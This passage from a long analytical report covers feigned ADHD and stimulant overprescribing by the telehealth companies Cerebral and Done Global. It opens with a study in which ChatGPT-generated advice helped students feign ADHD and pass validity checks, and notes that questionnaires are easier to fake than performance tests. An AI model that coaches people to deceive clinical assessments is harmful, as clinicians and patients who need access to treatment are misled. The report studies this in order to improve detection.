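Besides listing symptoms, a chatbot can answer questions about the assessment. Fuermaier and Niesten (2025), in *ChatGPT Helps Students Feign ADHD*, collected questions from 22 students, put them to ChatGPT and condensed the answers into an information sheet. They then randomly assigned 110 other students to three groups: 42 controls, 35 who feigned ADHD after learning about the symptoms, and 33 who feigned it after reading the sheet.

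The students with the chatbot's advice exaggerated their symptoms less and did less badly on tests of attention and memory. The differences were small to medium, but because of them the validity checks flagged fewer of these students. Fuermaier and Niesten concluded that public chatbots pose a significant threat to ADHD assessments, and advised clinicians to be careful about sharing test materials and scoring methods.

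Two master's theses from the same research group suggest that chatbot coaching mainly undermines questionnaires. *Can ChatGPT Help Students Feign ADHD?* (Bigeng, 2025) found that the Infrequency Index, a questionnaire measure, flagged 17.5% of chatbot-coached feigners, compared with 38.1% of those who had only symptom information. A performance test flagged almost the same share of each group (65% and 64.3%). In *The Role of AI-Consultation in Malingering Detection during ADHD Assessments* (Bensink, 2025), two performance tests used together flagged about three-quarters of the feigners, whichever kind of coaching they had received.

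This evidence is still thin. Bigeng's percentages come to 7 of 40 students in one group and 16 of 42 in the other, a gap that chance could partly explain. The theses may also share some participants with each other or with the published experiment, so counting them as three independent results would be a mistake.

A bigger problem is that all three experiments compared feigners with honest students, not with people who have ADHD. Bensink's specificity of 96.7%, for example, is for students doing their best, and real patients would probably fail more often. A clinic that tightened its cut-offs to catch chatbot-coached feigners could not estimate from these studies how many real patients it was turning away.

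The experiments also used outdated versions of ChatGPT, from mid-2025 or earlier, and no similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026 seems to have appeared. Better advice might make feigners harder to detect on performance tests too, but advice is of limited help when a person has to act on it quickly, at a screen, for two hours.

### How many real patients feign

Clinics can't count feigners directly, so they count people who fail validity tests and call their results "non-credible". Some of these people are feigning, some are exaggerating a disorder they have, and others do badly for reasons related to a real illness. Not all feigners want a drug. The 514 students in the ADHD Evidence Project's *Can College Students Trying to Fake ADHD be Detected* (2021) had all asked for an assessment to see whether they qualified for disability services.

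Estimates of how often adult ADHD assessments produce non-credible results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. According to Becke and colleagues, early studies that mostly used a single validity test found non-credible results in 15% to 48% of assessments. Later studies, many of which required a person to fail at least two tests, found 11% to 19%. Neuropsychologists asked for their own impression estimated around 20%, and a few studies have reported rates as high as 50%.

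The rate also varies with the setting. Fuermaier and colleagues give a range of 25% to 48% for college students who come for an evaluation. These students may want stimulants to help them study for exams or to give to friends.

Grandjean and colleagues put the rate of feigning among students at 5% to 50%, citing Sadek's review. The 5% looks like a mistake, because in Sadek's review it is the low end of the range for students who have ever used stimulants nonmedically, not for those who feign ADHD in an assessment.

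These estimates come mostly from universities and specialist clinics, so they may not apply to telehealth. A company that advertises quick ADHD appointments could attract more feigners than a hospital does. It could also attract many honest people who have spent months on a waiting list, which would lower the rate of feigning.

### What a failed test means

How much a failed test should count against someone depends on the base rate, the proportion of applicants who are feigning. Suppose 1,000 people apply for stimulants and 200 of them are feigning. The clinic uses a check with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, roughly what the computer battery achieved. The check flags 120 feigners and 80 genuine patients, and misses 80 feigners. A person who fails is probably feigning, but 40% of those who fail are genuine patients.

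If only 50 of the 1,000 people are feigning, as in the earlier screening-rule example, this weaker check flags 30 feigners and the same 95 genuine patients. About three-quarters of the people it flags are therefore genuine.

The general formula, with p for the base rate, is:

share of flagged people who are feigning = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The table applies it to these two cases and to the highest of the early single-test estimates.

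| Feigners per 1,000 applicants | Feigners flagged | Genuine patients flagged | Feigners missed | Share of flagged people who are feigning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 20 | 24% |
| 200 | 120 | 80 | 80 | 60% |
| 480 | 288 | 52 | 192 | 85% |

If fewer than one applicant in seven (about 14%) is feigning, someone who fails this check is more likely to be a genuine patient than a feigner. The later estimates of 11% to 19% fall on both sides of 14%, so a clinic without good data on its own patients can't say which is more likely.

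The check still helps somewhat. In the example with 200 feigners, a clinic that refused everyone flagged would approve 800 people, of whom 80 (10%) would be feigning, compared with 20% with no check. The clinic would also refuse 80 people who were not feigning, or fewer if it followed up failed tests instead of refusing outright.

A weaker check can perform worse than chance. Becke and colleagues used the Infrequency Index's results on the clinic's own patients to calculate how it would perform if 20% of ADHD patients were non-credible. Only 18% of the people it flagged would be non-credible, compared with 20% of patients picked at random.

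Flagging only people who fail two separate checks reduces false alarms. If the checks were independent and each had 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only 1% of genuine patients would fail both. With 50 feigners among 1,000 applicants, the clinic would flag 18 feigners and miss 32. It would also flag about 10 genuine patients, so nearly two-thirds of the people flagged would be feigners. In practice, more than 1% of genuine patients would fail both checks, because a patient who is exhausted or depressed may do badly on each.

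## Cerebral: prescription targets in a subscription business

Cerebral is an American telehealth company that sells mental health care by monthly subscription. In February 2021 it began treating ADHD, and its clinicians could prescribe stimulants after a 30-minute first appointment, a fifth of the time the computer tests in the German experiments took.

Most of what is publicly known about Cerebral's prescribing comes from a November 2024 non-prosecution agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) agreed not to prosecute the company over its past prescribing, and Cerebral accepted as true a 16-page Statement of Facts that quotes its internal messages. The statement is strong evidence of what managers wanted and knew, but much weaker evidence about patients, because the prosecutors were investigating a company and did not need to work out how many of its customers had lied.

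Kyle Robertson, a co-founder, was chief executive until May 2022 and appears in the statement as "Executive 1". Robertson did not make the admissions, which are Cerebral's, and he gives a different account of who was to blame.

### The service

Customers subscribed to therapy, medication management or both, and Cerebral matched them with a clinician. Most clinicians were independent contractors, who generally earned $35 to $45 a visit. Follow-up appointments came in 15-minute blocks, and Cerebral required them for ADHD patients and anyone on a controlled drug. The company had no offices where clinicians could examine patients in person, so its controlled prescribing relied on the pandemic waiver, as Healthcare Dive pointed out when the agreement became public.

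Cerebral grew very fast. By December 2021 it had 210,000 patients and 4,500 employees, and a $300 million investment round had valued it at more than $4.8 billion, according to Telecare Aware's *Teleprescriber Zealthy–and CEO Kyle Robertson–accused of asset fraud*. To find enough clinicians, it dropped some hiring steps that autumn. The share of applicants it rejected for lack of experience fell from 6–8% to about 1%, and some senior managers acknowledged that this had lowered the quality of its clinicians. Cerebral reversed the change in early 2022.

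Cerebral brought in patients through advertising. Some advertisements featured dancing pill bottles, and some linked undiagnosed ADHD with overeating in young women. Managers understood that these advertisements had no clinical or scientific basis. The advertisements may well have attracted people who mistakenly believed they had ADHD, as well as people who just wanted Adderall.

### How a retention target became a prescribing target

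A subscription company's income depends on how long customers stay. If a share r of subscribers stays each month, the average subscription lasts 1/(1 − r) months. To use invented numbers, if 80% stay each month, the average customer pays for five months. If the company raises that to 85%, the average rises to 6.7 months, which is a third more income per customer with no extra spending on advertising.

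Cerebral set numerical goals, called "Objectives and Key Results", and held particular employees accountable for the monthly figures on each. One goal was retention, the length of time patients kept subscribing. Robertson believed that patients who got a prescription stayed longer, so Cerebral made prescribing rates goals too, and Robertson placed two of them in the top tier. Cerebral's clinical advisory board included experts in psychology and psychiatry, but the company consulted none of them before it began its campaigns to raise these rates.

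Robertson's belief about retention may have been correct, perhaps for the innocent reason that patients whose treatment works want to continue. But people who misuse or sell the pills also have a reason to continue, and either kind of patient may cancel after a refusal. A company that judges its clinicians by retention therefore treats a mistaken refusal as a failure, which is reasonable, but it also treats a correct refusal as a failure and a mistaken approval as a success.

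Besides prescribing, Cerebral allegedly kept people paying by making it hard to cancel. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives for Unfair and Deceptive Conduct* describes a separate civil complaint in which the government alleged that Cerebral took millions of dollars from customers who had tried and failed to cancel. According to Telecare Aware, the company removed a one-step cancellation button at Robertson's direction. If so, Cerebral's retention figures partly reflected the difficulty of cancelling.

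### The first-visit target

The first metric was the share of first visits that ended with a prescription for any drug, controlled or not. Cerebral counted every patient on a medication plan, regardless of diagnosis or whether a drug was appropriate.

In May 2021 Robertson learned that this rate had fallen from about 95% in January to 91% in March. He ordered the company to bring it back to 95%, called this the "HIGHEST PRIORITY", and made the chief medical officer and two clinical managers responsible. Some of the company's leaders knew that no medical or scientific benchmark supported the 95% target.

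A 95% target allows five refusals or delays per hundred first visits. In July 2021 the chief medical officer told colleagues that there were good reasons not to prescribe at a first visit. The patient might not be ready for medication, might want time to think, or might be seeking drugs. If 5% of patients were feigning symptoms, as in the earlier screening example, a clinician who identified and refused them all would have had to prescribe to everyone else at the first visit to meet the target.

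In Cerebral's defense, these patients had chosen and paid for a medication plan, so a high prescribing rate was to be expected. Clinicians had also reached 95% in January 2021, before the campaign and the ADHD service began. Their rate then fell during the months when Cerebral launched that service. The new patients may have made clinicians more cautious, but this is only a guess because the company was changing in so many other ways.

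The campaign began gently in July 2021, when the chief medical officer and three clinical managers telephoned 45 clinicians to ask why their prescribing rates were high or low. In its notes for these calls, Cerebral claimed that the "vast majority" of its patients could benefit from medication and gave the best rate as 90–95%, adding that it was "not supposed to be 100%".

The rate kept falling, and by December it was about 83%. In January 2022 the leadership discussed praise for clinicians with high rates, and "re-education", disciplinary flags and dismissal for those with low ones. Cerebral adopted several of these measures. It told supervisors to speak to any clinician who had left more than 20% of patients without a prescription after the first visit, find out whether there was a valid clinical reason, and issue a flag or strike where appropriate. The company-wide figure was about 17%,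 so a clinician only slightly more cautious than average could expect to be questioned. The Statement of Facts mentions no similar threshold for clinicians who prescribed to nearly everyone.

From January 2022, Cerebral also offered supervisors bonuses that grew as their clinicians' first-visit rates improved. It paid only two people on this basis, $1,500 each, and in May it re-issued both bonuses on other grounds.

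### The stimulant target

In October 2021 Cerebral's leadership compared retention among ADHD patients who had no other diagnosis. It was about 5–8% better for those on a controlled drug than for those on a non-controlled one. Robertson called the difference "very significant". The difference doesn't show that stimulants made people stay, because nobody had assigned the drugs at random. Patients who had already done well on stimulants, for example, might have been more likely both to get them and to continue.

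At Robertson's direction, the company began to track the share of these patients who were on a stimulant. In November 2021 it was 52.7% of 2,128 patients, and managers planned to raise it to 70% within two months and eventually to "near 100%". Around that time, a former vice president, Matthew Truebe, made a similar allegation in a wrongful-dismissal suit. According to Telecare Aware's summary, he alleged that Cerebral wanted to prescribe ADHD drugs to 100% of diagnosed patients to keep them as customers.

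This metric was better designed than the first. It covered only people diagnosed with ADHD and excluded those with other recorded conditions, some of which can make stimulants a poor choice. Stimulants are also a first-line treatment for most adults with ADHD, and Robertson wrote that the company "should not be shying away" from them. If the diagnoses were sound, a clinic that prescribed stimulants to barely half of these patients might have been undertreating many of them, exposing them to the risks that Forrest and colleagues link to untreated ADHD.

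The weak point is the diagnosis. In August 2021 some clinicians reported that they saw many patients who might not have ADHD, that they were "solely dependent on what the patient is telling us", and that some patients became very angry when they didn't get a stimulant. A clinician in that position might record ADHD but start with a non-controlled drug, to help a patient who was probably honest without giving Adderall to one who might not be. The company's figures would have counted this as a departure from first-line care. Excluding patients with other conditions had a similar flaw, because a patient who hid an addiction would have looked like an ideal candidate for a stimulant.

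For a time, Cerebral emailed clinicians their ADHD figures every two weeks and asked them to review patients who had the diagnosis but no stimulant prescription. The emails suggested that at the next visit the clinician consider either switching the patient to a first-line drug or amending the diagnostic codes to better justify the existing treatment. Between December 2021 and February 2022, Cerebral emailed more than 500 clinicians and asked them to look again at more than 1,700 charts.

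Managers then checked the results for 800 patients flagged over one month. Clinicians had "addressed" 30% of the cases, and the managers concluded that 240 patients had received medication they would not otherwise have got. That conclusion seems hasty, because clinicians could address a case by changing the codes without prescribing a new drug, and some patients would have switched drugs without any email.

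Even so, 240 is a large number for an email campaign. To get from 52.7% to 70% of the 2,128 patients counted in November, Cerebral needed about 370 more people on stimulants. If all 240 had been among those 2,128 patients, a month of emails would have closed nearly two-thirds of that gap. This comparison is rough because the patient base was probably growing. The Statement of Facts also doesn't say how many of the 240 had ADHD and benefited, so readers can't judge from it whether the emails corrected poor care or caused it.

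### Payments tied to prescriptions

Cerebral paid clinicians an extra $10 for checking the PDMP, the state record of a patient's controlled drugs, each time they prescribed or renewed a stimulant for ADHD. For a visit that paid the clinician $35 to $45, the extra $10 was a 22–29% increase.

Paying clinicians to check the database is a good idea in principle, since contractors on a flat fee have a reason to skip unpaid work. Cerebral, however, paid only for checks on ADHD patients, although clinicians need the same information before prescribing any other controlled drug. Senior managers recognized that outsiders could see the payment as an incentive to diagnose ADHD, yet the company kept the restriction until May 2022. The payment also depended on prescribing. As the Statement of Facts describes it, a clinician who searched the database, found that the patient was already getting Adderall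 elsewhere and refused to prescribe would apparently have earned nothing for the search.

Cerebral's payments to covering nurses were harder to defend. When a clinician left or was unavailable, the company used what it called "Out of Office R.N.s" to make sure patients still got their prescriptions. It paid them $10 for each non-controlled prescription and $25 for each controlled one. Controlled drugs require more checks, which might explain part of the difference. But a covering nurse would often not have known the patient, and the pay scale offered no reward for deciding that a prescription should stop.

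Cerebral also tried to increase the number of people who could prescribe stimulants. From about August to December 2021, it offered $900 to nurse practitioners who obtained a DEA license in certain states and then completed roughly 100 to 300 first appointments with patients who reported having ADHD. Few if any met the conditions, so the offer probably had little effect.

### How patients used the gaps

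Cerebral had thousands of duplicate accounts, with one person holding several. Before 2022, multiple employees knew of more than 2,000 duplicate patient addresses, and staff had raised the problem with leadership. One employee warned that people were using duplicate accounts to "receive numerous prescriptions" from clinicians who couldn't see each other's treatment plans. Leadership agreed that it needed to prevent this but did not fully address it until at least early 2022.

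Some patients opened a second account because they had forgotten a password, not to get more drugs. They too were at risk, because two clinicians might unknowingly prescribe drugs that conflict. The Statement of Facts doesn't say how many duplicate accounts patients used to collect extra controlled drugs. It describes one definite case, in which a patient whom Cerebral had already flagged for misusing stimulants got stimulant prescriptions from several of its clinicians.

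That patient should have been easy to stop. Cerebral's records contained warning signs, and once a pharmacy had dispensed the first prescription, the PDMP should have shown it to the next clinician who checked. Either nobody checked, the entry had not yet arrived, or someone saw it and prescribed anyway. Better questions about symptoms would have made no difference. The kind of software British regulators now expect could have found many of the duplicates using addresses Cerebral already had.

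Other patients didn't need a second account, because before 2022 someone who had been refused a controlled drug could ask Cerebral for a different clinician. Staff warned the leadership, including the chief medical officer, that patients were using reassignment to find a more lenient prescriber. This is doctor shopping inside a single company, and it makes even strict clinicians' refusals less effective. If each clinician independently refuses 80% of deceptive requests, a patient who sees one clinician has a 20% chance of getting the drug, but a patient who sees five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). Real refusals would not be independent if each clinician read the previous one's notes and took them seriously, so a company could cheaply prevent much of this increase.

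Patients should be able to switch clinicians if theirs is rude or wrongly dismisses a real disorder. Cerebral could have allowed this while requiring the second clinician to consider the first one's reasons for refusing. But for a company trying to keep subscribers, the easiest response to an unhappy patient who asks for another clinician is to agree, because the patient is likely to cancel otherwise.

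### How much the pressure changed

Cerebral's first-visit prescribing rate fell from about 91% to 83% during the first months of the campaign, and it did not rise after December 2021, when the company turned to flags and bonuses. These figures don't support the conclusion that clinicians prescribed more because Cerebral set targets. The rate might have fallen further without the pressure, and the arrival of many new clinicians and patients makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. But if Cerebral could simply have dictated prescriptions, it would have come closer to its target.

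Clinicians resisted the metric. Some said it pressured them to prescribe and might look like "pill pushing". Cerebral included it once in its monthly reports to clinicians, then removed it. According to internal documents, managers "had to step back" from enforcement because of the reaction. The company also conceded that a low score was not clearly associated with poor care. Contractors paid $40 a visit had little job security, but many evidently kept using their own judgment.

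The stimulant emails seem to have been more effective than a percentage target, perhaps because they named particular patients and presented the change as good practice. They also influenced cases where the clinician had already accepted the diagnosis but was undecided about the drug. If Cerebral did cause improper prescribing on a large scale, it probably did so in these cases, with patients who may or may not have been truthful, and not through clinicians who ignored obvious lies.

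Patients' deception and the company's incentives are therefore hard to separate. The prosecutors mostly treated the customers as victims. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*, the head of DEA said that Cerebral had deceived patients "who were legitimately seeking medical care". But Cerebral's clinicians had complained of patients who wanted only a stimulant. Each description probably fits some of the 210,000 people. We can blame Cerebral with most confidence for the gaps its own staff had reported, because it could have closed them without deciding who was lying.

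### The end of controlled prescribing and the penalties

In March 2022 several of Cerebral's leaders wrote to Robertson that clinical quality and ethics were "not factored into decisions" and that the press was investigating the company. By May pharmacies including CVS and Walmart had begun to refuse Cerebral's prescriptions for drugs such as Adderall, according to Telecare Aware. A pharmacy chain can refuse all of a company's prescriptions instead of judging each one, but it then also turns away the company's honest patients.

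Cerebral dismissed Robertson on May 18, 2022. Two days later it stopped prescribing controlled drugs to new patients, except for opioid addiction. It renewed existing prescriptions only until patients moved to another provider or to a non-controlled drug. It stopped prescribing all controlled drugs on October 15, 2022, and has promised not to resume.

Under the 2024 agreement, Cerebral forfeited $3,652,000, the prosecutors' estimate of its extra revenue from ADHD patients on stimulants. This was about 1% of what it raised from investors in its December 2021 funding round. Prosecutors also set a fine of $2,922,000, after a 20% discount for cooperation, but deferred it because the company couldn't pay. They will waive the fine when the agreement's 30-month term ends in May 2027, unless Cerebral breaks the terms or its finances improve markedly. The consumer-protection case cost Cerebral more.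 It had to pay about $5 million in redress for customers and $2 million of a $10 million penalty.

The agreement does not protect individuals from prosecution, but no criminal charge against Robertson over Cerebral's prescribing appears to have become public. According to Telecare Aware, Robertson has said that investors pressed him to "sell more stimulants" and that the company made him a scapegoat when the investigations began. Cerebral's new management denied this. If Robertson is right, the pressure began higher up than the Statement of Facts suggests, with investors who would profit from growth and had no contact with patients.

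The government filed a civil suit against Robertson in federal court in Florida in 2024. Its claims about his time at Cerebral concern privacy, cancellation, fake reviews and deceptive practices in addiction treatment, not the distribution of stimulants. In April 2026 the government widened the suit and asked the court to freeze the assets of Zealthy, the telehealth company Robertson founded after Cerebral, and put it under a receiver. Fierce Healthcare's *DOJ seeks immediate asset freeze, receivership against telehealth company Zealthy* reports the central allegation, that call-center workers with no medical license routinely ordered prescriptions in doctors' names without the doctors' knowledge. Van Alstin's *DOJ seeks to freeze assets of telehealth company* notes that the court could also freeze some of Robertson's personal assets. The government has not proved these claims, and the FTC,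 the consumer-protection agency that worked on the case, still listed it as pending in September 2026.

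## Done Global: automatic refills and criminal convictions

Cerebral pressed its clinicians to prescribe more. Done Global, a smaller San Francisco company that also sold ADHD treatment by subscription, set up a system that let some patients get Adderall for years without speaking to a clinician again. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, the psychiatrist David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances. Stempel, reporting for Reuters, called the case the first federal prosecution of alleged illegal drug distribution by a telehealth company.

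Most of the public detail about the evidence comes from announcements by the prosecutors and investigating agencies, which summarize a long trial from one side. The verdict supports their general account, but the jury didn't have to decide whether every remark and number in it was accurate.

### The subscription

Customers paid a monthly fee for online diagnosis, treatment and refills. Maxwell (2026) puts the fee at $79 in *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six Years In Prison, $1 Million Fine*. Winkler (2025) reports in *ADHD Startup's Founder Is Found Guilty of Conspiracy in Adderall Case* that the company became a ready source of Adderall prescriptions for more than 100,000 patients. Winkler's report was for the Wall Street Journal, which had been publishing Done clinicians' complaints since 2022.

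Done spent over $40 million on social media advertising. Some advertisements offered easy access to stimulants. Others, according to DEA's *Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2026), persuaded people that they had ADHD when they were inattentive because of age or the lack of structure in working from home. Done also bought search advertisements aimed at people who wanted Adderall without a legal prescription, according to *Founder/CEO and clinical president of Digital Health Company convicted* (2025) from the IRS, which helped investigate. Done therefore advertised both to people who might sincerely believe they had ADHD and to people who simply wanted the drug.

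Spread over 100,000 patients, $40 million comes to about $400 each, or five months of fees. A customer who left after one month because a clinician said no would therefore have cost Done far more than they paid, although this estimate ignores the company's other costs and any other income.

### The first appointment

Done capped first appointments at about 30 minutes, roughly half the length of a typical examination. The cap alone doesn't prove much, since Cerebral's first appointments for ADHD were just as short. According to the 2024 indictment, Done's leaders claimed that short appointments were accurate enough because an online screening had already filtered out people who were unlikely to have ADHD. That might work for honest applicants, but volunteers in the faking experiments found questionnaires the easiest part of an assessment to fake. A screening form would therefore have done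 little to stop someone who wanted stimulants and had read about the symptoms.

The instructions to clinicians are more damaging evidence. The IRS describes an effort to place "hard limits" on clinicians' discretion. Managers pressed them to diagnose ADHD, and to prescribe stimulants even to patients who the clinicians believed did not have it or who were at risk of serious side effects. Brody encouraged them to disregard the standard diagnostic criteria and told nurses to keep prescribing to patients who were abusing other medications. Done fired or refused to hire clinicians who wouldn't follow these instructions.

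Prosecutors also alleged that Done limited the information its prescribers could see, according to NBC Boston. That would have made it harder for prescribers to catch patients who lied.

A clinician's refusal to prescribe was not necessarily final. Done offered a second opinion to patients who complained about being denied Adderall, much as Cerebral had let refused patients ask for another clinician. A second opinion is much less useful when the second clinician is under pressure to prescribe. Done also prohibited clinicians from discharging patients, so even a clinician who concluded months later that the diagnosis was wrong could not end the relationship.

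### Automatic refills

US law does not allow pharmacies to refill Schedule II prescriptions. Each new supply needs a new prescription, which gives the prescriber a regular chance to ask how the patient is doing. At Done, subscribers could choose to have the software generate a refill request every month after the initial diagnosis, and a prescriber would sign a new prescription based on that request, without asking how the patient was doing.

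The software wrote the refill requests, so a request didn't show that the patient was well, had taken the last month's pills or still wanted more. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Prescribers authorized refills for people in hospital under involuntary psychiatric holds and for people who had died.

Done would not pay for follow-up care, which discouraged its clinicians from looking more closely. Telecare Aware's *Chutes & Ladders*, summarizing the original charges, says pay depended solely on the number of patients who received prescriptions. Some nurse practitioners earned up to $60,000 a month for refilling prescriptions without any clinical interaction. A Cerebral contractor paid $40 a visit would have needed 1,500 appointments a month to earn as much.

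Prosecutors said that some clinicians signed a prescription every 30 seconds. At that speed, a month's refills for 50,000 patients would take about 417 hours, which three people working full time could cover. Thirty seconds might be enough to glance at a name and a dose, but probably not to open a patient's record and query the PDMP.

Brody's own prescriptions are the clearest example. DEA reports that he prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 members he had never evaluated, and that he never reviewed a patient record. That is about 60 pills per member, or one or two months' supply at common doses. He admitted that each refill took 30 seconds. His prescriptions made up about 1% of all the pills Done arranged, so other prescribers must have signed for nearly all the rest.

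Refilling a stimulant without a monthly appointment is not reckless in itself. Ordinary doctors don't see every stable patient each month either, and doing so would take up patients' time and money. But Done's refills continued unless someone intervened, and the company paid nobody to do that. A safer system could have stopped the refills after a set number of months until someone had spoken to the patient, or as soon as a relative or hospital reported a problem.

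### Warnings

Clinical leaders at Done repeatedly warned those running the company of "legal consequences". Ruthia He told staff who raised concerns that she would buy a luxury car for the first person to get arrested. When one prescriber worried that the company's practices were illegal, Brody told her to prescribe "no matter what and not worry about going to jail".

These remarks mattered in court because bad medical practice is not automatically a drug crime. Prosecutors had to show that the defendants knew the prescriptions were improper, and someone who talks about arrests, jokingly or not, has at least thought about the possibility.

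Relatives also repeatedly warned Done about patients with bipolar disorder, psychosis brought on by Adderall, or other conditions that stimulants could worsen. Three mothers testified that they had tried desperately to stop Done from prescribing to their children, and that Done ignored them. Careful clinics seek out this kind of outside evidence, but Done kept prescribing even when families volunteered it.

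Maxwell reports that at the sentencing hearing, Kimberly Atwood said her brother Michael had died after a Done provider misdiagnosed him and he relapsed following treatment. Her account doesn't establish how far the prescription caused his death. According to Telecare Aware, the indictment alleged more generally that Ruthia He and Brody carried on after learning that members had overdosed and died.

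### False assurances to insurers and pharmacies

Many insurers pay for a stimulant only after the prescriber has justified it, a step called prior authorization. In its requests, Done falsely stated that it followed the standard criteria for diagnosing ADHD and used urine drug screens, and that patients had already tried non-stimulant drugs without success. Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers paid about $12.3 million as a result. Customers whose insurance covered the pills had more reason to keep paying the monthly fee.

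This is also gaming, but by the company rather than by patients. An insurer that read only the request was in much the same position as a doctor reading a false questionnaire.

Pharmacies could see the problem more clearly because they received the prescriptions in bulk. In 2022 CVS and Walmart stopped filling prescriptions from both Done and Cerebral, according to Telecare Aware. Done's leaders responded by claiming to have robust compliance measures. They also denied that Ruthia He, who had no medical training, had the final say over clinical practices, although internal documents showed that she did.

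Ruthia He then created a second entity, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get around the pharmacies' blocks, much as a patient might open a duplicate account. It isn't clear how many prescriptions got through this way, but blocking a sender by name is weak protection when the sender can easily form a new company.

### Whether patients had to lie

Some of Done's customers probably set out to deceive it. Its search advertisements were meant to attract people looking for the drug. MobiHealthNews' *Done Health CEO and clinical president arrested for alleged $100M scheme* reports that the indictment alleged Done's leaders knew of social media posts about how easily people could get stimulants through the platform. Some of the people sharing that advice presumably wanted stimulants for reasons other than trouble concentrating.

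None of this gives a number, and prosecutors described the customers in two different ways. After the verdict in 2025, they accused Done of "targeting drug seekers". In the 2026 sentencing announcement, they emphasized Americans whom the company had deceived into believing they were ill. The descriptions could be true of different customers, but some customers could fit both. A clinician might class someone as a drug seeker even though an advertisement had convinced them that they needed Adderall.

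At the first appointment, a conscientious clinician with half an hour and no outside records may well believe a patient who lies convincingly, and some of Done's prescriptions must have started that way. In other cases the clinician did not believe that the patient had ADHD but faced pressure to prescribe anyway, so any of those patients who were lying could get the drug even though the lie had failed.

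Patients had almost no opportunity to lie at the refill stage, because nobody asked them anything. Brody did not read their histories, so false ones could not have misled him, and refills were issued even for a patient who had died. Better detection of feigned symptoms would not have prevented these prescriptions.

Automatic refills also made each earlier mistake worse. A clinician who wrongly approves someone in January has a chance to catch the mistake at an appointment in March, but with monthly refills and no appointments, it leads to twelve prescriptions by December. Refills also continue for an honest patient with the wrong diagnosis, or one who did well on the drug at first and then became ill.

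So the trial is good evidence that a company can overprescribe on a large scale without patients deceiving it, but we can learn little from it about how many patients would try to deceive a more careful company.

### The defense and the verdict

Done said that it ran a technology platform connecting patients with medical professionals, that it did not itself prescribe, and that clinicians used their own judgment. After the arrests in June 2024, the company said that it strongly disagreed with the charges and had worked to make mental health care accessible to tens of thousands of Americans "trapped in a spiraling national crisis". Brody's lawyer, Valery Nechay, told Stempel that Brody had dedicated his life to his patients, had not intended to do anything unlawful and had become a scapegoat.

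The point about access deserves some weight, because many adults struggled to find a psychiatrist during the pandemic, and some of Done's patients surely had ADHD and benefited from treatment. A licensed clinician also signed every valid-looking prescription and could have refused. The government evidently regarded others besides Ruthia He and Brody as responsible. Within weeks of their arrest, it charged four more people in connection with the alleged scheme, according to *4 More Charged in Connection With Alleged Adderall Prescription Scheme* (McLaughlin, 2024).

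The claim that clinicians used their own judgment is much harder to accept. A company that forbids clinicians to discharge patients, pays them nothing for follow-up and fires those who object has taken over much of the prescribing decision, whatever its contracts say.

The trial lasted nearly two months, and the jury deliberated for three days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Founder of ADHD Telehealth Startup Guilty of Drug Charges* (2025). On November 18, 2025, the jury convicted both defendants of conspiracy to distribute controlled substances, four counts of distributing them, and conspiracy to commit health care fraud. It also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. After a grand jury demanded Done's records, she told employees to use encrypted apps for sensitive business, turned on disappearing messages, and deleted documents. Some of the deleted material encouraged providers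 to prescribe Adderall to people without ADHD.

### The sentences

On July 7, 2026, Judge Charles Breyer sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two. Each must also pay a $1 million fine and serve three years of supervised release, and victims will receive restitution. The maximum for the drug offenses was 20 years.

Brody apologized in court to patients and staff and said "I chose poorly". Ruthia He said in tears that she had hoped to make a positive impact. Maxwell's report of the hearing and DEA's announcement don't give Breyer's reasons for either sentence. Unlike Brody, Ruthia He ran the company and was convicted of obstruction. Prosecutors also pointed to her attempts to leave the country. Agents had stopped her on the way to the airport in February 2023, and after surrendering her passport she secretly obtained a Chinese travel document. Any of this could help explain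 why her sentence was three times as long as Brody's, but that is an inference.

Telecare Aware reported after the hearing that Brody plans to appeal. It mentioned no appeal by Ruthia He.

The official totals shrank between the verdict and the sentences:

| Measure | After the verdict, November 2025 | At sentencing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scheme | $100 million | $90 million |
| Stimulant pills | Over 40 million | Over 37 million |
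| Payments by insurers | About $14 million | About $12.3 million |

The lower headline figures appear in *Founder/CEO and Clinical President of Digital Health Company Sentenced* (2026), from the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG). The government's announcements don't explain the change or apply it consistently. DEA's headline on the same day still gave $100 million, and an official quoted beneath it spoke of 40 million pills.

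All three figures fell by between 7% and 12%. Prosecutors may have used a narrower definition for sentencing, such as a shorter period or only the prescriptions they could tie firmly to the two defendants, or they may have corrected the data. Either way, the change is small and doesn't alter the character of the case.

More importantly, neither pill total measures how much went to people who didn't have ADHD. The government calls all 37 million pills unlawfully distributed, but that doesn't mean they all went to fakers or addicts. A prescription's validity depends on what the prescriber did, so the government can be right even if many of the patients had ADHD.

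### The charges against the company

A month after the verdict, a grand jury indicted Done Global itself. The Justice Department's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* lists charges of drug distribution, health care fraud and obstruction, much like those against Done's founder. The grand jury also charged Mindful Mental Wellness, the entity that allegedly helped Done get its prescriptions past the pharmacies, with conspiracy to distribute drugs.

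The Justice Department more often settles with companies, as it did with Cerebral, and Bloomberg Government's *Telehealth Firm Indicted on Alleged $100 Million Adderall Scheme* called this indictment highly unusual. Settlement talks failed before the trial and again after the convictions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Digital health company Done indicted on alleged $100M illegal Adderall distribution scheme*.

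A company can't go to prison, but on the drug charges Done could be fined up to twice the gross profits or other proceeds. If the court counted most of Done's revenue, that fine could far exceed the two executives' fines. These charges remain allegations, and Telecare Aware had found no further news of them by July 2026.

### Patients who might lose treatment

On June 13, 2024, the day of the arrests, CDC issued a health warning about their possible consequences. *Disrupted Access to Prescription Stimulant Medications Could Increase Risk of Injury* (2024) estimated that a disruption at the company could affect as many as 30,000 to 50,000 adults across all 50 states.

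By 2024 pharmacies were already short of several stimulants, including immediate-release Adderall, so even a Done patient who quickly found a new doctor might not find the pills. Prosecutors blamed Done for making an earlier stage of the shortage worse in 2022 by using up supplies that other patients needed.

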